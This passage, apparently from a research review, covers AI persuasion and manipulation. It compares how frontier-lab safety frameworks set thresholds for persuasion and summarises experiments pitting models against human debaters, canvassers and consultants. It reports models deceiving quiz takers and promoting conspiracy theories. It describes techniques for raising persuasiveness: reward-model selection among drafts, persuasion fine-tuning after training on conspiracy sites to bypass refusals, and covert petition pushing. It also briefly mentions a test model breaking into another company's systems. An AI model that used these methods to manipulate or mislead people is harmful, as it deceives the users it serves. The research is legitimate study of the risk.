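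The lack of tiers also leaves a gap in how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the company reviews the tiers for each category and adds a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It can do neither for manipulation. Staff may still object to releasing an unusually manipulative model, but they have no agreed level to cite.

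When OpenAI announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves out persuasion, "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The company therefore has two frameworks that list different risks, and it says they may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI seems to have added manipulation back because of legal requirements, since it did not claim to have found new evidence that manipulation was dangerous.

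OpenAI uses one list of categories for California and the EU and doesn't say which law each category is meant to satisfy, so the list doesn't show that both laws cover manipulation. Only the EU Code is known to name it.

### The unfinished revision of the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI is also revising its older framework, but for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. In August 2026, the company pointed to the warning signs about Astra's skill at cyberattacks and to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, which an unreleased OpenAI model had carried out during testing. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and release. Constantin called this a rewrite and noted that most of the framework dates from December 2023.

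The August announcement describes stronger barriers between models and the internet, more research on making models behave as intended, and closer monitoring during training, but it does not mention persuasion. The new monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A model that talked an employee out of a safety check might count as trying to defeat a safeguard, but OpenAI designed the system mainly around what models do with computers.

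On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has sections for the same three tracked categories as the 2025 framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had not returned persuasion to the categories it tracks most closely, nearly six months after it listed harmful manipulation for regulators.

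### Google's threshold, and the companies that have none

Google DeepMind's threshold describes a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company added it in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026. Google, like OpenAI, calls its approach exploratory, but it has at least described a level of capability that would be too dangerous without further safeguards.

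Unlike OpenAI's 2023 levels, Google's threshold doesn't compare the model with a human, so a model could meet one standard and not the other. A model might persuade better than every professional and still influence people too little to cause severe harm. Another might be no more persuasive than an ordinary fraudster but do great damage because it can run thousands of conversations at once. Google's wording is closer to the main concern, which is severe harm, but a comparison with humans is much easier to test.

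The two companies also draw different conclusions from the idea that manipulation causes harm slowly. Google uses it to argue against more expensive security. OpenAI's fifth criterion goes further and excludes from its tracked categories any harm that is neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. Google's conclusion is easier to defend. If criminals steal a manipulative model, a slow harm gives society some time to respond, so weaker protection may be good enough. Google can still test for the harm without paying for the most expensive security.

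Most other developers have no threshold for persuasion. In METR's comparison, only Google DeepMind and Nvidia covered the risk. The elements METR identifies in such policies include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, and efforts to avoid underestimating what a model can do. If a policy leaves out persuasion, these commitments don't apply to it. The company may still ban manipulation in its usage rules, as OpenAI does, but it hasn't promised to find out how manipulative a model is before releasing it.

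### Which thresholds an experiment could show to be crossed

OpenAI's former Medium level for persuasion is easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign participants to talk with either a model or a randomly chosen person, and have both argue for the same position. If the model changed opinions as much as the human persuaders did, it would have reached the level.

The main difficulty is that OpenAI did not specify how close the results must be to count as "comparable". If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a study with 100 participants in each group would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way on the difference between model and human. Such a study might find no significant difference even if one persuader were clearly better. To have a good chance of detecting a 3-point gap, researchers would need roughly 1,100 people per group, which a large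 AI company could afford.

**The High level** is much harder to test, because OpenAI didn't say who counts as a country-wide change agent. If it meant someone like a famous protest leader, researchers could remove the leader's name from a speech and compare its effect with that of one written by the model. But such leaders also persuade people through their reputation, their followers and repeated appearances in the news. The experiment would leave most of this out, so a model could match the speech and still have far less influence on a country than the leader.

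The Critical level would require researchers to show that a model can get almost anyone to act against their own interests. They could ethically test this only with small losses, for example by having the model try to persuade participants to give up part of their payment for the study. Even if nearly everyone agreed to give up £2, that would be little evidence that the model could persuade them to betray a state secret.

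A negative result would be more informative. If "almost anyone" means 95% of people, and 30 out of 100 participants refuse to give up even £2, the model has not shown critical ability in that setting. Better instructions or a longer conversation might still succeed.

Experiments can test only part of Google's threshold. They can show whether a model substantially changes what people believe or do in, say, a simulated financial decision. To judge whether the same ability would cause severe harm in the world, Google would also have to estimate how many people would encounter the model, how often someone would use it to manipulate them, and what they would do as a result. Two teams could agree on the experiment but disagree on these estimates, and therefore on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

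OpenAI's 2026 document contains no criterion for persuasion that experimenters could test a model against. Researchers could show that a model manipulates people effectively, but no result would put the model in a higher tier.

None of the company documents in the table mentions tailoring in its threshold or definition of the risk, so a developer could comply with any of them without finding out whether personal data makes its model more persuasive.

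| Document | Date | Is persuasion listed? | Threshold | Comparison point | Is tailoring named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* | December 2023 | Yes, as one of four tracked categories | Four levels, from Low to Critical | From a low-quality article to a country-wide change agent; none at Critical | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | April 2025 | No | None | None | No |
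| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Yes, as harmful manipulation | One exploratory level | The size of the change and the resulting harm | No |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | May 2026 | Yes, as harmful manipulation | None | None | No |

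## Experiments that pit AI against human persuaders

Researchers can directly test whether AI is more persuasive than people by having both argue for the same position with randomly assigned participants. Taken together, such experiments until 2025 found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In a much larger series from 2026, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested, including champion debaters, although all the conversations were typed and between strangers.

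### Choosing the humans, the format and the measure

The result can depend on which humans the model is compared with. Someone on an online survey panel who gets a flat fee for writing an argument has little reason to write a good one, so even a mediocre model may beat them. Professionals are harder to beat, but only on tasks close to their own work. For example, a good doorstep fundraiser may type slowly. Bonuses make the comparison fairer by giving people a reason to try. Preparation time also helps, because a model has information about almost any policy before the conversation starts, and a person who has just seen the topic may not.

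A draw between AI and human persuaders using fixed messages doesn't show which would be more persuasive in a live conversation, where they have to think of answers on the spot.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as winning. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. But raters can award the win to a side they still disagree with, so a win is weaker evidence of persuasion than a change in the listener's own view.

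Results may also depend on whether participants know they are facing an AI. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. Their success rate fell by 80% if they began by disclosing that they were AI. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The results may differ because people can hang up on a sales call, whereas survey participants have agreed to read to the end. Experiments that do not tell participants they are facing an AI measure how persuasive undisclosed AI is, which is the relevant case for fraud and covert influence but not for a chatbot that people open themselves.

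### GPT-4 against political consultants

For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues asked eight American political consultants and GPT-4 to write short persuasive messages in late 2023. The messages argued for or against three statements, on vaccine mandates, rigged elections and the deportation of immigrants. The researchers showed the messages to 4,955 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans.

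GPT-4 beat the consultants by an average of 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against one. Its advantage came entirely from messages associated with the American right, such as the claim that elections are rigged, where it won by 3 to 6 points. On messages associated with the left, it roughly tied with the consultants. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at making a case they didn't believe. They don't seem to have put less effort into the right-wing positions, since they wrote about as much for those as for the left-wing ones.

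The consultants had other handicaps. They may be more used to writing slogans or full speeches than messages of under 200 words, and campaigns often develop their material in teams over weeks. There were also only 18 human messages, three for each position, so one weak message could lower the result for a whole category, however many people read it. The tie on left-wing messages is the sounder result, because in those the consultants were arguing for their own side.

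The researchers also tried a crude form of microtargeting, in which GPT-4 wrote in the language of the reader's own party. Overall, these messages were not significantly more persuasive than its ordinary ones. Readers correctly identified the party it was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too weak to be a good test.

Participants were poor at spotting AI. Of those who had read only messages written by humans, a quarter thought an AI had written them.

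### Why the pooled result was close to zero

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies with a total of 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and humans. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025 and published the analysis in December. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is half a point, with a margin of error from 1.2 points in favour of humans to 2.3 in favour of AI.

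This estimate of the average is fairly precise, but the average isn't very informative. About three-quarters of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some of the experiments used GPT-3 to write a single short message about vaccination, and others had Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold a conversation about politics. If AI is slightly less persuasive than humans in one setting and more persuasive in another, the average can be near zero without accurately describing either.

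Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used fixed messages. The effects of AI model and format are hard to separate because every GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 result came from a fixed message and every Claude result from a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate them statistically. Their combined model suggests that AI does much better against humans in conversation than in fixed messages, but also that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that the model may be fitting noise, since it has five factors and only 12 results.

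In one of the pooled studies, the human messages came from non-experts on a crowdsourcing platform. Weak opponents make it easier for AI to win, so they can't explain why it didn't. But the humans it matched were often amateurs, so the analysis provides little evidence about how AI compares with experts. Two of the 12 comparisons used readers' judgements of how effective a message was instead of measuring changes of opinion.

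Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI beats humans in the newer experiments because they put frontier models in live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis is too small to show it, and the later experiments provide better evidence.

### Truth and lies in a paid quiz

One of the seven pooled studies used a quiz in which every question had a correct answer. Participants took the quiz online for a reward while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading well. For each question, the experimenters told the persuader to argue for either the correct answer or a wrong one. Another group took the quiz alone.

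| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's truthful persuasion helped people more than the human persuaders' did, and its deceptive persuasion did nearly twice as much harm as theirs. Claude's safety training didn't stop it from misleading people who stood to lose money.

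A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, gave less clear results. DeepSeek persuaded people of wrong answers more often than humans had, but was not significantly better at persuading them of right ones. Human persuaders had already succeeded about 90% of the time with right answers, which left little room for improvement. The follow-up also reused the human persuaders from the first experiment, so chance differences between the two sets of participants could have affected the comparison.

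Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further one, mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After participants had confidently rejected one of its falsehoods, they went along with it 61% of the time, down from 73%, whereas human persuaders lost almost nothing in the same situation. This is some evidence against the fear that influence builds up with repetition, at least when people can spot the AI's errors. People sometimes know the answer to a quiz question, but they would find it harder to tell that a chatbot was wrong about the effects of a tax reform.

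### Debaters, canvassers and £1,000 prizes

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to give human persuaders the best possible chance against AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The first three were about British policy and the last was about giving to charity.

In the policy experiments, each persuadee first rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions by answering three questions on 0 to 100 scales. A web application then randomly assigned them to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at the time, or, as an active control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. After the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, they answered the same questions again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini,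 all instructed to supply plenty of information, the approach that had worked best in earlier research.

The humans came from four groups. Expert persuaders could choose their issues and research them in advance, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | How they qualified or prepared | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Signed up through Prolific, an online research panel | 8.2 pp |
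| Tournament winners | 87 | Came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Had competed at world championships; held about five practice conversations | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically had about 10,000 career conversations; received the issues a week ahead | 5.9 pp |

AI moved people by about 14 points in the first two experiments. The canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, moved people by 6.9 points, a little over half as far as the AI they competed against. The canvassers and debaters did better against AI than random laypeople did, but no group of professionals was clearly better than the amateurs who had won the tournament. Experience in canvassing or debating seems to have carried over only partly to online chat.

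AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the debaters' experiment alone and by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled all three policy experiments. Both leads are well beyond what chance would explain.

Because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals, the researchers also estimated how much persuaders differed within each group. They found very little variation, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across groups, and no individual human who was more persuasive than AI. If that is right, a debater who matched AI would have to be more than six standard deviations above the debaters' average. I would treat this calculation with caution, since each debater held only about 18 conversations and the spread used for debaters comes from the other groups.

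### Coaching the humans and slowing down the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers gave 43 elite debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in the first experiment, and the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

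The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally the AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The limited version had a target of 51 words and replied after a delay of about 92 seconds.

Models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. The new target was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected. For example, if a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, against a debaters' average of 51, its target for the second half would be (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51.

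The constrained AI, which lacked the ordinary AI's advantage in speed and length, did 4.2 points worse than the ordinary one. That made it about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were some of the best in the world, though the margin of error means either could be slightly better.

### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it gave more information. They used an automated system to count fact-checkable claims, and found about 37 in an average conversation with the ordinary AI and 12 with the constrained one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders no longer clearly differed in persuasiveness.

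Persuadees' ratings are consistent with this. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only half as much. They also rated the slowed AI as more human-like, yet it persuaded them less, so seeming human can't have been the main reason the AI was persuasive.

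Two rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. Human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or good listening in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. In the quiz experiment, Claude's advantage seemed to come partly from words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "absolutely", but in the later experiments AI used fewer such words than humans did and was still more persuasive.

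The evidence for the claim-count explanation is good but not decisive, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The handicap changed length, speed and information together, and waiting a minute and a half for each reply may have bored people. A cleaner test would hold length and delay fixed and vary only the number of claims.

If the explanation is right, returns should also diminish, because persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 roughly triples the number, so to gain as much again, the AI would need to make about 114 claims in a single conversation, and few people would read them all.

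It is still unclear why more claims persuade. Each one may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. It may also be that a list of 37 claims is more likely to include one that suits the listener. This last possibility bears on tailoring, because an AI that covers every likely concern may not need to know in advance which one matters to the listener.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The developer's choices therefore matter a great deal, since the audience can't be relied on to notice errors.

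### Donations to Save the Children

Because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up, the fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of these canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about another topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

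Compared with the control group, AI increased the average share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers increased it by 6.6 points, or about 7 pence. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also donated larger amounts.

The researchers had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, a method that earlier work had found effective. Part of its lead may therefore come from this strategy, which a human could also learn. The people being persuaded rated AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, including emotional ones. These ratings probably reflect their general impression more than its technique, because people who feel convinced tend to rate everything highly.

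This is stronger evidence than an attitude scale because people gave up real money. But they had just received that money, the sum was only 21 pence, and the cause, helping children, was popular. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people could be persuaded to give their savings to a stranger.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the persuadees again. Among the 2,782 people from the policy experiments who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

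About six-sevenths of AI's effect on attitudes had therefore disappeared. The remaining effect is still notable after a single 14-minute chat, and suggests that people had not merely been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers registered their plans for the main experiments in advance but not their plan for this follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution.

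Fading on this scale would not stop a fraud, or a campaign that held its conversations in the week before an election. Lasting political change would take repeated conversations, and these experiments don't show whether further ones would restore the effect, add to it or irritate people.

### Text, strangers and small stakes

The chat window favoured AI because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to stop people from using AI-written answers, but a real campaigner would have a file of ready-made arguments. Speed and volume seem to explain most of AI's lead, so the rules may have increased it.

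Speech would remove much of that advantage. At an ordinary speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long to a reply to one remark. Voice and body language might also help a human, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

The one large comparison by telephone used older technology. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to collect overdue debts. In a randomised experiment, AI called some borrowers for the first five days, while humans called the others from the start. By day five, AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than humans had. Humans then took over all the cases, and most of the gap closed within days, but a small part remained a year later.

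Borrowers were also less likely to promise an AI caller that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one. People may feel less obligation to a machine than to a person. The AI callers dated from around 2021, before ChatGPT, so the result is a poor guide to how well a current voice model would do. It is still a useful warning that persuading people to repay a debt may differ from persuading them to agree with a policy in a survey. Repayment is costly and unwelcome, and a sense of obligation may matter more to borrowers than a long list of facts.

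The humans in these experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A friend or family doctor starts with trust that neither a canvasser nor a chatbot has. Nobody tested the very best persuaders, whom Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places a tier above the typical professional. The canvassers and debaters were experts, but they worked in an unfamiliar medium, and the experiments don't show how AI would compare with a gifted diplomat who has known a minister for years.

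Finally, the persuadees had volunteered and were earning about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to stay and read long messages that many people would skip on their own phones. Linch and Tadepalli accept that AI beats professionals under these conditions but doubt that it does so in ordinary life, where a persuader must first get someone to reply.

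## Experiments on what makes a model persuasive and what it can change

To judge whether its model could become dangerously persuasive, a developer has to estimate how persuasive anyone could make it. A campaign could give the same model better instructions or train it further, so comparing the model with a debater isn't enough. Researchers measure what such changes add by having different versions of an AI argue for the same positions, then comparing the people each version talked to with a group that had no persuasive conversation.

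The largest set of these experiments is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (the levers study), which *Science* published in December 2025. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Most of them discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, and everyone rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid.

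Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations moved them by 2.9 points more than the message for GPT-4o and 3.6 points more for GPT-4.5. Part of this difference may come from length, since nine minutes of chat can include more arguments than 200 words. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. In the later experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers, about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

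The researchers varied the size of the model, its training and its instructions, and also checked how many of its claims were accurate:

| What changed | Models | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | Open models with identical chat training | +1.8 pp | Larger models were more accurate |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations | Llama 3.1, small and large | +0.3 pp, within chance | +4.9 pp |
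| A second model picks the most persuasive reply | Llama 3.1, small and large | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| The March 2025 version replaces the August 2024 one | GPT-4o | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | All for persuasion; GPT-4o (March 2025) for accuracy | +2.3 pp | −16 pp |

### Size matters less than later training

Developers first train a model to predict text, which takes most of the computation, and then turn it into an assistant through post-training. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the same post-training to a range of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each tenfold increase in training computation raised persuasiveness by roughly the same amount.

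Across all the models, including commercial ones, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.6 points. The best models of early 2025 moved people by about 10.6 points, so a model with a hundred times their computation would reach nearly 14. Doubling the effect through computation alone would take almost seven tenfold increases, or about five million times as much, if the trend held that far.

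Among commercial models, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equally large, but the difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed between the two versions. A routine update can therefore make an old test result obsolete even if the model hasn't grown.

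### How a reward model picks the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, so that it would imitate them, but this barely helped. A reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, worked better. They made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. It then took part in new conversations as follows:

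1. The participant writes a message, for example that a new tram line would cost too much.
2. The persuading model drafts several replies. According to the preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), it drafted 12 in one experiment and 20 in another.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each draft added, and predicts how persuasive the result will be.
4. The system sends the draft with the highest score and discards the others. The participant answers it, and the process starts again.

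The average gain per reply from this method is roughly *r* × *s* × *m*. Here *r* is the correlation between the drafts' predicted and true persuasive effects, *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best draft typically lies above the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, *m* is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. If *s* is 0.5 points and *r* is 0.5, using the reward model to choose among 12 drafts adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.63, or about 0.4 points per reply. Writing 20 drafts would add little more, but more varied drafts or a better reward model could add a lot.

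Using a reward model to choose among draft replies added only 0.6 points on average for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because those models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. All the drafts also followed the same persuasion strategy, so a system that could switch strategies mid-conversation might do better.

The method helped weak models most. It raised the effect of the smallest Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can enforce its usage rules. The main expense is the training data. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, paying participants for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about $170,000, which a national campaign or a government could easily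 afford.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment from October 2026 with a different result on fine-tuning. In it, 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The control group read neutral texts. The others read arguments tailored to a profile of each reader and written by GPT-4 or one of three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

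The researchers first trained Llama on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, which increased its effect by 73%, or 0.30 SD. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of arguments for the same claim to favour the one that had persuaded people more. This added only 0.03 SD, perhaps because the pairs came from the same data as the fine-tuning.

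The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The Llama models in the levers study were already competent chat assistants before they were fine-tuned to persuade, while Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained to imitate conspiracy blogs and had more room to improve. I would still give the larger study more weight. In the smaller one, GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the 6-point effect of GPT-4o's written messages, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

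### More claims, and more false ones

In the levers study, the model followed one of eight randomly assigned instructions. The simplest was to be as persuasive as it could. Others described strategies such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the simplest instruction.

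Models tended to be more persuasive under instructions that led them to make more fact-checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. This fits the later finding that AI beat debaters largely by giving more information. The evidence here is somewhat stronger because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, although each instruction also changed the tone and structure of the conversation.

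The number of claims can't fully explain the increase in persuasion. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point increase. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps clearer arguments or ones more relevant to what the person had just said.

An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the automated fact-checker's reliability on messages from other models is less certain.

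Accuracy fell most where models made the most claims. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. A participant would therefore have read roughly nine false claims instead of about two. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

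False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the other conditions, false claims also had no clear added effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that produces many facts quickly gets more of them wrong.

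### What a simple test would miss

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a determined persuader could achieve by combining the best model, training and instructions. They used a statistical model to predict the effect of every combination in their data, selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and checked how much those participants' views had actually changed. The prediction for each conversation came from other people's results, so a few conversations that went well by chance could not inflate the estimate.

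These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who had initially disagreed, they produced a shift of 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. About 30% of the claims made in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Using personal data added little, at most one point with any method.

A tester who only told a model to be persuasive would have measured about 8 points, about half the 15.9 points that the best combination achieved. The higher figure isn't an upper limit, because it covers only the combinations in the study, all with models from before mid-2025. To find a model's limit, a developer would have to search for the best instructions, train the model for persuasion and let it draft several replies, much as a capable misuser would.

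### Candidates and conspiracy theories

Policy attitudes may be easier to change than a choice between presidential candidates, because many people have no firm opinion on a given policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change candidate preferences before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

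PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that this shift was on a 100-point scale of support, and also describes experiments in Canada and Poland. The effect is less than half the average for policies in the levers study, though the countries and conversations differed. It is large compared with the effect of the political adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested, which was equivalent to a little over 1 point out of 100.

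In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. In November 2026, Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg released the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials. Velez and colleagues cite its pooled estimate that AI conversations reduced conspiracy belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That would be about 11 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

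*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is persuasive mainly when it has the truth on its side. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The models substantially raised belief as well as lowering it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose chatbot promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative than the others did, and came away with more trust in AI.

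Some differences favoured the truth. Arguing against a theory produced more large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of promoting one. When the researchers asked participants to write mock social media posts, debunking had a large positive effect on the posts and promotion had little effect. People who half-believed a theory after the chat therefore did not necessarily spread it. People who are already sure of their view may be harder to move in either direction than these undecided participants.

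Telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This seems to conflict with the levers study, in which lying didn't help. The subject matter may explain the difference, because most policy debates have true facts on both sides, while few true facts support a false conspiracy theory.

### Petitions and donations

In most of these experiments, participants responded only by moving a slider. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. The petitions covered topics such as nuclear weapons, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign without revealing this aim, while a control group discussed a neutral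 topic such as recycling. The conversations lasted about seven minutes.

Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. AI increased the share who did so by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second used newer models and instructions designed to prompt action, but some of its petitions were also different, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI had become more persuasive.

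Donations rose less. In the first experiment, participants gave an average of 8 pence more from their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that organisation when they could redirect it to another charity. In a dull task where each click raised 3 pence, participants made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and that increase depended partly on a single petition about child poverty. AI's lead over professional canvassers in raising money for Save the Children came from a separate experiment.

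### Why attitudes and actions can come apart

AI increased both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.

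These correlations are less conclusive than they look because they rest on few data points. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.6 to nearly 0.8 in the second. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

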